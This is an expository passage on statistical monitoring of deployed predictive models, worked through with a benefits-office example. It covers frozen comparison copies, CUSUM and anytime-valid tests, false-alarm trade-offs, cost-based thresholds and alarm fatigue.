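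Leaving the whole monitor unchanged can also fail if the monitor reads signals from inside the model. Using recordings of real robot arms, Jadhav and colleagues measured how often a failed attempt got a higher risk score than a successful one, where 0.5 is chance. After a switch to a new task or model version, an unchanged monitor scored 0.54 and one that kept learning scored 0.66. Before the switch, the unchanged monitor did better, scoring 0.62 against 0.56. Operators of this kind of monitor therefore have to recheck it whenever the model changes substantially.

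### Models that adapt without outcomes

Some models adjust to new inputs without being told the right answers, for example by changing themselves to make more confident predictions. This can help when the inputs shift, but the model can also collapse and give the same answer to everything. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, developed a monitor for such models. Its baseline is the original model's error rate on its original data, plus a tolerance. Like Zhang and colleagues' monitor, it raises an alarm when a cautiously low estimate of the average error so far exceeds the baseline. Here, the average covers every version of the model used since deployment.

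To estimate errors without known outcomes, the monitor counts the cases on which the model is uncertain. Suppose the model is uncertain on 12% of current cases and was uncertain but correct on 4% of the original cases. The monitor then estimates an error rate of at least 12 − 4 = 8%. It sets the cut-off for "uncertain" using 1,000 original cases with known answers and resets it after every update, because an update can make the model more confident without making it more accurate. The lower bound holds as long as the share of uncertain but correct cases has not grown by more than the current share of confident but wrong ones.

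Schirmer and colleagues tested the monitor on image classifiers, with a tolerance of 5 points and up to a 20% chance of a false alarm over a run. It raised no alarm on ordinary photographs with any of the four adaptation methods they tried, and it raised one within 25 steps on heavily distorted photographs. On satellite images from successive years, the error rate rose but stayed within the tolerance, and the monitor raised no alarm. When the researchers deliberately made a model adapt too fast, it ended up assigning every picture to the same class, and the monitor raised an alarm shortly afterwards.

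The assumption held in most of these tests, but checking it requires the outcomes that the method is meant to work without. Uncertainty also worked badly for methods that adapt only a model's final layer, so the researchers had to find another measure for those. In the benefits office, uncertainty would fail when the link to the tax agency breaks, because the false zeros would make the model more confident while its error rate tripled.

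### Running a frozen copy beside the live model

The office can avoid several of these problems by keeping the last approved version running on every application without using its decisions. When the outcomes arrive, the office compares the two versions' errors on the same cases. This comparison accounts for harder cases because they affect both versions. It also shows the total effect of all updates since the last review, including small losses that might be missed if each update were checked separately.

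| Live model's error rate | Frozen copy's error rate | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 5% | The updates have made the model worse |
| 7% | 7% | Harder cases, or a fault that affects both versions |
| 5% | 7% | The live model has adapted to drift, or to corrupted outcomes |
| 7% | 8% | Both have got worse, and the live model is still ahead |

A brake that fired only when the live model did worse than the frozen copy would catch only the case in the first row. The office therefore also needs an absolute limit on the live model's error rate, and it should report any large gap between the two models to staff, whichever is doing better. Returning to the frozen version would help only in the first case.

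The copy is also useful before any outcomes arrive. When the two versions agree on an application, they are both right or both wrong, so their error counts can differ by at most the number of applications on which they disagree. If they disagree on 5 of the day's 1,000 applications, the office knows that evening that the updates added at most 5 errors.

When the live model and the copy disagree more often, staff can find out which is right by checking the cases where they disagree first. Suppose a bad update has raised the live model's errors to 70 a day, while the copy would still make 50. If the live model alone is wrong on 30 applications and the copy alone on 10, they disagree on 40. Staff who check 20 of these would find the live model wrong in about 15. If the two versions were equally good, the live model would be wrong in 15 or more of the 20 only about 2% of the time. One day of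 these checks gives stronger evidence than two weeks of checking 20 random cases a day, where chance alone would produce a result as bad as the expected one about 7% of the time. Staff still need the random checks because a broken tax link gives both versions the same false zeros, and they may agree on the same wrong decisions.

Running a copy of the old version adds a negligible computing cost for the benefits office, but with a large model it can nearly double the cost of running the system. The operator can reduce this by running the copy on a random fifth of the cases. Maintenance may be the larger burden, because the copy needs the same inputs in the same format as when it passed its review. If the office drops a question from its form, someone has to supply a substitute for the missing answer, or the copy's errors will no longer be a useful comparison.

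A frozen copy is less useful where the live model's decisions determine which outcomes the operator sees. If a lender's live model rejects an applicant whom the copy would have accepted, the lender doesn't learn whether that person would have repaid. It can count such disagreements but can't easily tell which model was right.

The copy also has to be replaced from time to time, because it ages and a change in the law can immediately make it wrong. Each replacement moves the baseline and creates another opportunity for bio-creep. One of Feng and colleagues' rules might limit this. It accepts ordinary updates that are not much worse than earlier versions, but a version becomes a new benchmark only if tests show it is better than the previous one. The benefits office could apply the same standard when replacing its frozen copy, testing each candidate against all the earlier copies on recent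 cases judged under current law.

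## Setting the threshold: false alarms against delay

The benefits office has chosen confirmed errors as its main trigger metric and 5% as the normal rate. It still has to decide how many errors should set off the alarm. It must also define "false-alarm rate", because people use the term for three different quantities.

### Per check, per year and over a lifetime

The false-alarm rate per check is the chance that one check of a healthy system raises an alarm. The yearly rate is the average number of false alarms per year for a healthy system, so it also depends on how often the office checks. The lifetime rate is the chance that a healthy system ever raises a false alarm, however long it runs.

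The simplest brake counts each day's errors and raises an alarm when the count reaches a limit. The table gives approximate figures for three limits. The detection times leave out the 14-day label delay.

| Limit on daily errors | False alarms per check | False alarms per year | Chance of any false alarm in ten years | Average time to detect the 7% fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67 | 1.1% | 4 | Over 99.9% | 1.5 days |
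| 71 | 0.24% | 0.9 | Over 99.9% | 2.1 days |
| 82 | 0.0012% | 0.004 | 4% | 13 days |

A false-alarm rate of about 1% per check means a false alarm every three months. Even with a limit of 71, a false alarm within ten years is almost certain. Raising the limit to 82 cuts that chance to 4%, but the office then takes 13 days to detect the fault instead of two.

Every extra metric adds false alarms. If the office checks five independent metrics daily, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, at least one goes off on 1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9% of normal days, or about 18 days a year. Metrics that tend to rise and fall together cause fewer false-alarm days, but never fewer than the three or four a year that a single metric causes.

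### Correcting for many checks

The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. To keep the total at 1% a day, the office would allow each of its five metrics 0.2%. The limit holds whether or not the metrics are independent, though it is stricter than necessary when they move together. The correction raises the threshold for every metric, which slows detection.

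*When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring on census records with 14 variables. It drew each day's batch from the same records as the reference data, so every alarm was false. One method it tested was the population stability index, with ten bands and the common threshold of 0.2.

| Cases per day | Days with a false alarm, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| 50 | 30.0 |
| 100 | 29.0 |
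| 150 | 12.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 |
| 250 | 0.4 |

With 300 or more cases a day, the index raised no false alarms. Sampling noise explains most of this pattern. With ten equally full bands and n cases, chance alone gives the index an average of about 9/n, which is 0.18 for 50 cases and 0.045 for 200. At 50 cases, a healthy variable therefore averages just below the threshold, so at least one of 14 variables is likely to cross it. The benefits office has enough applications overall to avoid this, but if it applied the same rule to a group with 50 applicants a day, it could expect an alarm almost every day.

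Singh's published counts don't support the paper's claim that the Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms in the other statistical tests but made them somewhat less sensitive. Singh ran three tests both with and without the correction, and the false-alarm counts are identical at every batch size. The detection results include no corrected tests. Singh also gives the corrected threshold as 0.007, although 0.05 divided by 14 is 0.0036. Even without the correction, the counts look too low for one of the three, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares one variable at a time. Fourteen independent tests at 5% would raise a false alarm on about half of all quiet days, but Singh counted at most 0.4 days in 30. Perhaps the software had already applied a correction to both versions. The mathematics of the correction doesn't depend on this study, but we can't tell from Singh's results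 how much the correction reduces detection.

The study also used only one dataset and five random repetitions of each setting, and its quiet days had no weekends, holidays or seasons, so a real system would probably raise more false alarms. Still, it illustrates why a low false-alarm rate is not enough to recommend a method. When Singh gradually raised the ages in the data by 20 years, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raised an alarm on 90% of the days after the change began and the stability index on 84%. A third method, maximum mean discrepancy, had few false alarms but never detected the change.

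Repeating one test over time raises the chance of a false alarm, just as running many tests at once does. *Who Drifted* (2026) examined this for systems in which one language model grades another's answers. The usual practice, which it calls a rolling test, compares recent grades with a baseline at the 5% level after every new observation. On two datasets where nothing had changed, this test raised a false alarm in 75% and 67% of runs. A test designed for continuous checking did so in 3%. When there was a change to detect, the rolling test seemed fast partly because some of its alarms came before the change.

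The office could also apply the Bonferroni correction over time, by giving each successive check a smaller share of a fixed allowance. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, found that this made the test much less able to detect a rise in errors. The correction counts each check as a new test, even though it reuses nearly all the data from the one before.

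### CUSUM

A daily limit also ignores evidence from earlier days. If the office sees 65 errors on each of four days in a row, it has good reason to suspect a fault, but every day is still below the limit of 71. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, trace this kind of rule to Walter Shewhart's work on factory quality control in the 1920s. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed adding up the evidence instead, a method called CUSUM (cumulative sum).

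To use CUSUM, the office chooses a normal error rate, 5%, and a faulty one that it wants to detect, 7%. Each confirmed outcome then adds a score to a running total. The score is the natural logarithm of how much more probable that outcome is at the faulty rate than at the normal one:

- a wrong decision scores ln(0.07 / 0.05) = +0.336
- a right decision scores ln(0.93 / 0.95) = −0.0213

The total W starts at zero, and after the nth outcome, with score sₙ, it becomes

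Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + sₙ)

The office raises an alarm when W exceeds a threshold b. One wrong decision adds about as much to W as 16 right ones subtract. At the normal error rate, there are 19 right decisions for every wrong one, so W keeps falling back to zero. When the error rate is 7%, there are only about 13, so W climbs. The scores add up to −3.4 on an average normal day and +3.8 on an average day with the fault.

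Without the floor at zero, the total would fall far below zero during a long healthy period. After 100 normal days it would be about −339, and the fault would take some 90 days to bring it back to zero. With the floor, CUSUM starts almost from scratch whenever the evidence for a fault disappears.

### Choosing b and predicting the delay

The false-alarm measure for CUSUM is the average run length, which is the average number of observations between false alarms when nothing is wrong. A bound that goes back to Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, guarantees that

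average run length ≥ eᵇ

If the office wants at most one false alarm a year on average, it needs a run length of at least 365,000 decisions. It can guarantee this by setting b = ln(365,000) = 12.8.

The delay depends on how quickly the total climbs once the fault has begun. The average gain per decision is the information that a decision carries about the fault, which statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a normal error rate p₀ and a faulty one p₁, it is

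I = p₁ ln(p₁ / p₀) + (1 − p₁) ln((1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀))

For 5% and 7%, this gives 0.07 × 0.336 − 0.93 × 0.0213 ≈ 0.00377. Dividing the height of the threshold by the average gain gives the approximate delay:

delay ≈ ln(average run length) / I = 12.8 / 0.00377 ≈ 3,400 decisions

The office makes 1,000 decisions a day, so about 3.4 days of outcomes are enough to trigger the alarm. Outcomes arrive 14 days after the decisions, so the alarm comes about 17.4 days after the fault begins. By then the system has made about 350 extra wrong decisions, 280 of them before the first outcome from the faulty period arrived.

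This is a first-order formula, so its relative error shrinks towards zero as false alarms become very rare. Lorden proved that no rule with the same average run length can achieve a shorter worst-case delay in that limit. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work, CUSUM achieves this optimum with the same threshold, the logarithm of the required run length. Moustakides later proved that CUSUM with an exactly tuned threshold has the shortest worst-case delay at every run length, not just very long ones. These results assume independent observations and known distributions before and after the fault.

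Because of the logarithm in the formula, making false alarms much rarer adds little delay. If the office wants one false alarm in ten years instead of one a year, b rises by ln(10) = 2.3 and the delay by about 610 decisions, or 0.6 days. Halme and Koivunen simulated this with bell-shaped noise and found that the delay grew linearly with the logarithm of the run length, at the rate the formula predicts. The daily limit lacked this advantage in the earlier table, where going from about one false alarm a year to about one every two centuries added 11 days to the delay.

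Lorden's bound is only a minimum, and here it is far below the true figure. Each decision moves the total very little, so reaching 12.8 by chance takes much longer than the bound suggests. A standard approximation for the true average run length is

(eᵇ − b − 1) / I₀

where I₀ is the average fall in the total per decision when nothing is wrong, 0.0034 in this case. It puts the office's false alarms roughly 300 years apart. A threshold of about 7 would produce one false alarm a year and detect the fault in about 1.6 days. Halme and Koivunen note that operators can find such a threshold by simulating healthy data.

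The unused margin is still worth having, because the office doesn't know its normal error rate exactly. If the true rate were 5.3%, the threshold of 7 would cause a false alarm about every ten weeks, while the threshold of 12.8 would cause one about every ten years. The higher threshold delays the alarm by less than two more days, on top of the 14-day label delay, so it seems the better choice for a fault of this size.

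### Small faults and small groups

The information per decision, I, grows roughly with the square of the rise in the error rate, so small faults take much longer to detect. If the rate goes from 5% to 5.5%, I falls to 0.000255 and the delay becomes 12.8 / 0.000255 ≈ 50,000 decisions, or 50 days. With the label delay, the alarm comes after about 64 days. At five extra errors a day, the small fault causes about 320 extra wrong decisions before the alarm, nearly as many as the 7% fault causes before its alarm.

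For small faults, the choice of threshold matters more. The table compares the threshold from Lorden's bound with one that produces a false alarm once in 365,000 decisions in practice, using the approximation above. The times again exclude the label delay.

| Fault | Threshold from Lorden's bound | Threshold tuned to the true run length |
|---|---|---|
| 5% to 7%, all 1,000 daily decisions | 3.4 days | 1.6 days |
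| 5% to 5.5%, all 1,000 daily decisions | 50 days | 14 days |
| 5% to 7%, a group with 50 daily decisions | 68 days | 33 days |

CUSUM outperforms a daily limit most clearly on the smaller rise. With a limit of 71 errors a day, which causes about one false alarm a year, the office would detect the rise to 5.5% after 53 days on average. A tuned CUSUM with the same false-alarm rate would take about 14 days. For the 7% fault, the difference is only half a day.

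The 50-day and 14-day figures apply only if the office has set up CUSUM for a rate of 5.5%. With the scores for 7%, the total climbs only when the error rate exceeds about 5.9%, so a lasting rise to 5.5% might go unnoticed for years. With the scores for 5.5%, the 7% fault takes 7.3 days to detect instead of 3.4. The office can run both versions and raise an alarm when either crosses its threshold, an approach Halme and Koivunen describe for changes of unknown form. To keep the same guarantee for the pair, the office adds ln(2) = 0.7 to each threshold, which lengthens the delays only to about 3.6 and 53 days.

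Detection is also slow in small groups because they supply few decisions a day. The 7% fault still takes about 3,400 decisions to detect, which is 68 days for a group with 50 applicants a day. This assumes the same run length of 365,000 decisions, which for this group means one false alarm in 20 years. If the office accepts one a year from this group alone, the delay falls to 52 days. Severe faults are still quick to detect. If the error rate among the 100 self-employed applicants a day triples from 5% to 15%, a CUSUM set up for that change needs about 180 decisions, or less than two days.

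If each of 20 groups produces one false alarm a year, and there is one real fault a year across all of them, about 20 of every 21 alarms will be false. Halme and Koivunen suggest that operators with many data streams control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. This suits an office that responds to each group's alarm separately, for example by sending only that group's cases to staff, but it suits a brake on the whole system less well, because any false alarm there stops everyone's decisions.

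CUSUM's scores also require the probability of each outcome before and after the fault. The office can estimate these for right and wrong decisions, but may find it harder for a harm score that counts a wrong refusal as five times as bad as a wrong grant, because a fault could change the mix of errors in many ways. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (Ram and Ramdas, 2026) derives the delay for a quantity that lies between fixed limits, when the operator specifies only the highest acceptable average. The delay is again the logarithm of the run length divided by the information per observation, but the information now measures how far the faulty data are from the closest distribution with an acceptable average. The paper also constructs a method that reaches this delay when false alarms are very rare.

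### Anytime-valid tests

CUSUM will eventually raise a false alarm, however high its threshold. An anytime-valid test instead limits the chance of ever raising one to a level the operator chooses, such as 5%, even if the operator checks after every case indefinitely.

Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, explain such tests as a series of bets. A gambler starts with a stake of 1 and bets against the claim that the system is healthy. Each bet must be fair, meaning that the gambler's expected wealth doesn't grow if the claim is true. A gambler who makes only fair bets and never borrows has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning 1 into 20. If the office raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20, its lifetime false-alarm rate is therefore at most 5%.

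For the benefits office, a suitable bet multiplies the wealth by 0.07 / 0.05 = 1.4 after a wrong decision and by 0.93 / 0.95 = 0.979 after a right one. At an error rate of 5%, the expected multiplier is 0.05 × 1.4 + 0.95 × 0.979 = 1, so the bet is fair. At 7%, the wealth grows. The logarithms of these two multipliers are the CUSUM scores, so CUSUM is the same bet, except that it tops the wealth up to 1 whenever it falls below 1. These top-ups keep CUSUM ready for a fault that starts late, but they also make a false alarm certain eventually.

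An anytime-valid test needs another way to stay sensitive to faults that begin late. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, divides the original stake among all possible starting times, giving a bet that starts at time t a share of 1 / (t(t + 1)). These shares add up to 1, so the lifetime guarantee holds. Suppose the office starts one of its bets each day. The bet that starts on day 100 has a stake of about 1/10,000, so it has to grow roughly 200,000-fold before the wealth reaches 20. If the 7% fault begins that day, this takes about 3.2 days. If the fault begins after ten healthy years, it takes 5.2 days, compared with 3.4 for CUSUM with the threshold from Lorden's bound. For a rise to 5.5%, with bets designed for it, the delay after ten years is 76 days, compared with 50 for CUSUM.

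So the longer the system has been healthy, the more delay the stronger guarantee adds. Halme and Koivunen likewise warn that methods that limit the lifetime false-alarm rate by raising their thresholds over time can become very slow to detect a fault that starts late.

Podkopaev and Ramdas were the first to use these tests to monitor a deployed model's error rate. The operator can use their test without knowing the normal error rate or the size of the fault. Like the later monitor by Zhang and colleagues, it raises an alarm when a cautiously low estimate of the current error rate exceeds a cautiously high estimate of the normal one plus a tolerance. The low estimate remains valid however often the operator checks it. The operator can split a 5% allowance for mistakes evenly between the two estimates. The test also works when outcomes arrive late, and it can weight errors differently as long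 as the weights have an upper limit.

The tolerance lets the test ignore harmless changes. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a model to read handwritten digits, set a tolerance of ten percentage points, and then showed the model altered images, including some with blur or added zigzag lines. Only moving the digits within the picture consistently pushed the error rate past the limit, although people can read such digits easily. The test tracks the average error rate since monitoring began, so a long healthy period can hide a new fault, as it can with Zhang and colleagues' monitor.

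Farran's monitor is a more recent test of this kind, for models that state how probable each outcome is. It checks whether outcomes keep falling in the same places within the model's predictions, so it can detect that a model has become overconfident even when the number of errors stays the same. The monitor ranks each new result among all earlier ones. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely. The monitor bets that some ranks will come up more often than others, and it uses the ranks seen so far to choose which ones.

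Farran simulated 10,000 data streams, each with 2,500 healthy cases followed by 2,500 after a change, and set the lifetime false-alarm limit at 5%. The monitor raised a false alarm in 3.8% of the streams and detected the change in the rest. Detection took an average of 77 cases for a sudden change, 189 for a gradual one and 1,919 for one that at first affected only some kinds of case. Page-Hinkley, a close relative of CUSUM, raised a false alarm in 99.6% of the streams with the default settings of a popular software library, which were plainly wrong for the data. In *Who Drifted*, a properly tuned Page-Hinkley test stayed within its false-alarm limit but missed a subtle change.

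An older method called ADWIN, which compares recent data with earlier data, did better than Farran's monitor in this test. It gave false alarms in 0.9% of the streams and detected the sudden change after 27 cases. But ADWIN has no lifetime guarantee, and 2,500 healthy cases are less than three days' work for the benefits office. Farran's monitor also has drawbacks when used for a brake. It reacts to improvements as well as faults, and it may miss a fault that begins after a long healthy period, because the new results gradually become part of the history it compares against.

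*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes GLIDE, a ready-made software library for tests of this kind. Its monitors accept cases in batches, such as a week's worth, with correct answers for only a few cases in each. The guarantee is approximate and requires enough known answers in each batch for the batch average to follow a bell curve. Staff at the benefits office check 20 random cases a day and find one error on average, which is too few errors for the bell curve to hold. The office would have to combine several weeks of checks into one batch.

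If the benefits office will run its brake for decades and investigate each alarm, it can plan for one false alarm a year and use CUSUM, which is simpler. A lifetime limit on false alarms makes more sense for a trial of a few months, or where one false alarm would lead managers to switch the brake off.

### When cases depend on each other

Both guarantees can hold when there is some dependence between cases. The bets remain fair as long as the chance that the next decision is wrong never exceeds 5%, whatever happened in earlier cases. An average error rate of 5% is not enough. Kurečka and colleagues state their guarantee under this condition, which is also enough for Lorden's bound.

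Errors that come in clusters violate the condition. In an extreme case, the office's applications might arrive in groups of five workers from the same employer, and every error might come from a mistake in the employer's records that makes all five decisions wrong. The average error rate would still be 5%, but CUSUM would count each mistake five times. With the threshold of 12.8, which should allow at most one false alarm a year, it would raise one roughly every two weeks.

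Seasonal variation has a similar effect. If the normal error rate is 4% in some months and 6% in others, CUSUM's total no longer falls in the 6% months, and it would probably cross the threshold in most of them. An anytime-valid test of a fixed 5% error rate would fail in the same way.

Han and Qu (2026) show in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* that a false-alarm guarantee can fail badly on real data. They monitored forecasts of quantities such as electricity use, road traffic and weather, using an anytime-valid test with a lifetime false-alarm limit of 5%. They added no faults, so the limit would allow alarms in about seven of the 135 runs on average, but all 135 had at least one. The same software raised an alarm in at most one of 60 runs on simulated independent scores, which suggests that the data caused the alarms. Some alarms may have reflected real changes, since nobody had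 shown that the data were free of drift. Part of the problem also came from a monitor that used the errors of the same learner it was adjusting, as in the later study by Han, Li and colleagues.

Two methods designed to guarantee a long average run length, including a version of CUSUM, did no better. When Han and Qu replayed the data through them, both raised alarms in all 135 runs at every threshold tested. With a required run length of 10,000 steps, one method raised a median of 320 alarms per run, while independent data would have produced about five at most.

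The benefits office can reduce dependence between errors before it sets a threshold. It can count all applications that rely on the same employer's records as one case and use a separate normal error rate for each season. It can also calculate each score from the probability of an error given everything it has observed so far. *Modeling and Quickest Detection of a Rapidly Approaching Object* (2023) summarises a result by Tze Leung Lai that CUSUM keeps its run-length guarantee if the scores are calculated this way. The office would then need a good model of how its errors depend on each other, and a mistake in that model would again cause false alarms.

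A false alarm does harm only through the response that follows. In Han and Qu's system, each alarm made the forecasting model adapt faster. During one disturbance in the weather data, repeated alarms kept adaptation fast, which made one model's error about 12 times as large as it would otherwise have been. Han and Qu conclude that the field has plenty of detection methods but lacks a response that does only limited harm when the alarm is wrong.

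## How many false halts are worth accepting

The benefits office can set CUSUM to make false alarms as rare as it likes, but the rarer they are, the slower the detection. It can weigh a false halt against a late one if it measures the harm from both in the same unit, such as wrong decisions. Each day that the 7% fault goes undetected causes 20 wrong decisions.

Suppose a false alarm freezes a healthy model for five days while two members of staff look for a fault that isn't there. Without its latest updates, the model makes two extra errors a day, or 10 in all. If the office treats one person's working day as equivalent to four wrong decisions, the ten staff days add 40, so the false halt does as much harm as 50 wrong decisions. A suspension does more harm because applications pile up. If staff can decide 200 a day, 4,000 applications are waiting after five days. If each of these counts as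 a twentieth of a wrong decision, the backlog adds 200 to the 40 for staff time, for a total of 240. Any false halt also weakens trust in the next one, and that loss is harder to quantify.

### The best interval between false halts

Factory engineers have set alarm thresholds by cost since the 1950s. *Economic Design of Memory-Type Control Charts* (Ahmadi-Javid and Ebadi, 2017) traces the approach to a 1956 paper by Duncan. Engineers add up the costs of sampling, of searching after a false alarm, of running with a fault, and of finding and repairing it, then divide the total by the time from one repair to the next.

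A simpler version is enough for the office. Let K be the cost of a false halt and T the number of years between false halts, so that false halts cost K / T a year. Let F be the number of faults a year, H the harm a fault does per day, and D the information the office gains about the fault per day. CUSUM's delay grows with the logarithm of the run length, divided by the information, so

yearly cost = K / T + F × H × (ln T / D + a constant)

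The constant includes the 14-day label delay, which no threshold can change. Raising T makes the first term smaller and the second larger. The total is lowest where the two effects balance, that is, where K / T² = F × H / (D × T). Solving for T gives

T = (K × D) / (F × H)

The office gains 1,000 × 0.00377 = 3.77 units of information a day. With one fault a year, the best interval is 50 × 3.77 / (1 × 20) = 9.4 years. The table shows the loss at other intervals, measured in wrong decisions a year, excluding the 280 that each fault causes during the label delay.

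| Years between false halts | CUSUM threshold | Cost of false halts | Cost of detection delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5.8 | 200.0 | 25.3 | 225.3 |
| 1 | 7.1 | 50.0 | 32.6 | 82.6 |
| 9.4 | 9.4 | 5.3 | 44.4 | 49.7 |
| 100 | 11.7 | 0.5 | 57.0 | 57.5 |

The threshold can be somewhat too high without doing much harm, but setting it too low can do a lot. Even with the best threshold, the label delay is by far the larger source of harm, so learning outcomes sooner would help the office more than tuning the threshold further.

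The formula is approximate because it assumes CUSUM's total is zero when the fault begins, although the total may already be higher by chance. Ahmadi-Javid and Ebadi found that a standard cost formula from 1986 was wrong for charts with memory, though many later papers had applied it to them. In their tests on EWMA charts, which track a weighted average of past data, the formula's cost was off by up to 20%. They recommend simulation instead, and 10,000 simulated cycles gave costs within 2% of those from 100,000.

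### How the answer moves

| Change to the example | Best interval between false halts |
|---|---|
| None | 9.4 years |
| A false halt costs 240, as with a suspension | 45 years |
| One fault every ten years | 94 years |
| Four faults a year | 2.4 years |
| The fault raises the error rate only to 5.5% | 2.6 years |
| The fault raises the error rate to 15% | 35 years |
| 50 applications a day instead of 1,000 | 9.4 years |

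A worse fault justifies a higher threshold. A fault five times as large does five times the daily harm but provides nearly 19 times as much information, so the office can demand much stronger evidence and still stop it quickly. The number of applications doesn't directly affect the threshold because it changes harm and information in equal proportion, though false halts might also be less disruptive in a smaller office.

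The office has to guess most of these inputs, above all the number of faults a year. A wrong guess about that number does limited damage. If the office plans for one fault a year and gets four, its 9.4-year interval leads to about 13 more wrong decisions a year than the best interval would. If it gets one fault in ten years, the increase is about 4.

A wrong estimate of the normal error rate matters more. If that rate is really 5.3%, the threshold meant to produce a false halt every 9.4 years produces one about every 11 months. The earlier threshold of 12.8 guards against this, and if the rate is in fact 5%, it adds fewer than 20 wrong decisions a year. It is therefore the safer choice for an automatic halt. The office can also replace one guess with a measurement by freezing a healthy system for a few days as a drill and counting the extra errors and hours of work.

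### When acting on alarms makes things worse

A brake can also be worse than no brake. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) tested this on two models that control a robot arm in simulation. They saved the state of each attempt at regular steps and restarted from those states 128,340 times. In some restarts the robot carried on, and in others it first made a fixed recovery movement. One model failed 66 times on the main test. In 14 of those failures, there was a moment from which carrying on would have succeeded at least half the time. With the recovery movement also available, the number rose to 34. Whether an alarm at a given moment was useful could therefore depend on how the robot responded to it.

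The researchers also considered a simpler response, which is to stop the attempt and start again. They calculated its value from ordinary records, without using the simulated branches. Let p be the share of attempts that fail. Stopping pays only if the false-alarm rate among successful attempts is below

f* = p / (1 − p) × (average saving per failure) / (cost of a false alarm)

In the calculation, a reset counts as 1 and a typical successful attempt as 0.1. One monitor, which raised an alarm when the arm had stopped making progress, caught 88% of the first model's failures, on average at step 133 of 220. This saved the equivalent of 0.079 resets per failure. A false alarm wasted the equivalent of 1.24 resets, because the robot had to be reset and then repeat a task it was about to finish. With 13.7% of attempts failing, there were 0.159 failures for each success, so the monitor broke even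 if it raised false alarms on 0.159 × 0.079 / 1.24 = 1.01% of successful attempts.

The researchers had set this monitor's threshold for a false-alarm rate of 5%, but the rate on new attempts was 7.25%. Acting on its alarms raised the cost of a completed task by 28%. For the other model, the break-even false-alarm rate was 0.45% and the actual rate was 7.04%. Even for a detector that recognised every failure at the first step, the break-even rate would have been only 2.0% to 3.3%. When the researchers chose thresholds by cost instead, five of eight combinations of monitor and response raised no alarms on new attempts, and none was clearly better than never intervening.

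Alarms were more useful when failures were common. With deliberately weakened robots, one monitor reduced losses in three of six tests, with the largest reduction where 34% of attempts failed. Switching from a reset to the recovery movement also cut the extra loss from intervening by a factor of 3 to 13.

*The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in software agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in many steps. If an intervention rescues a share r of the tasks that would have failed and ruins a share d of those that would have succeeded, it helps only when the failure rate exceeds d / (r + d). Intervening on the predictions of a model that forecast failures very accurately still lowered one agent's success rate on a question-answering test from 64% to 38%. On a set of household tasks, a 50-task pilot gave r = 12% and d = 56%,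 so the break-even failure rate was 82%. The agent failed on 89% of these tasks, and the full test found a small gain of 2.8 percentage points. The pilot is an easy safeguard, but only about five of its 50 tasks succeeded without intervention, which is very few for estimating d.

The benefits office can reuse the structure of these calculations and the practice of using the realised false-alarm rate, but not the robot percentages. A failed robot attempt ended by itself after 220 steps, so stopping it early saved little, whereas a fault in a decision system continues until somebody finds it. Suppose that without a brake, staff would notice the 7% fault after 60 days. A brake with the 9.4-year threshold stops it after about 16 days and prevents about 880 wrong decisions. If each false halt counts as 50 wrong decisions, the brake would break even at about 17 false halts for every real fault,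 though the best rate is far lower. The robot study also counted only time and resets, since all its failures were simulated timeouts, while a wrong refusal of benefits can leave somebody without money for food.

### Why rare faults make most alarms false

Even a good detector gives mostly false alarms if real faults are rare enough. With a limit of 67 errors a day, the office gets about four false alarms a year. In ten years with one fault a year, it would see about 40 false alarms and 10 real ones, so the probability that an alarm is real is 10 / (10 + 40) = 20%. With the same detector but only one fault in those ten years, the probability falls to 1 / 41, or 2.4%.

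Axelsson made this point about computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999). He imagined a small network that logs a million records a day, 20 of which come from intruders. A detector that flags all 20 and wrongly flags one innocent record in 100,000 raises 10 false alarms, so two-thirds of its alarms are real. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, only 2% of its alarms are real.

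If a threshold is chosen by cost, the proportion of halts that are false stays the same however rare faults are. The formula for T implies that the number of real halts per false one is F × T = K × D / H, which doesn't depend on the fault rate. For the office it is 9.4, so about one halt in ten should be false. If faults become ten times rarer, the best interval between false halts becomes ten times longer. The office can therefore judge its threshold by the share of halts that turn out to be false, without knowing the fault rate, but it will need years of halts to estimate that share.

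### Whether staff stop responding

A high share of false alarms can also change how people respond to the real ones. The best evidence comes from hospitals. *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* reports on 36 nurses filmed at a children's hospital in 2012 and 2013. On the general ward, only 1% of the alarms about patients' vital signs required action. Nurses outside the room took an estimated 7.7 minutes to respond to a potentially critical alarm when the patient's monitor had produced fewer than 30 needless alarms in the previous two hours, and 15.6 minutes when it had produced 80 or more. The sample was too small to adjust for workload or for how ill the patients were, either of which could explain part of the difference.

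A follow-up study by Bonafide, Localio and Holmes (2017), *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms*, again found that fewer than 1% of alarms required action. HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* reports that nurses took an average of 1.2 minutes to respond to alarms for a lethal heart rhythm and 10.4 minutes to respond to others. The researchers suggested that years of needless alarms might affect response times more than needless alarms in the past few hours.

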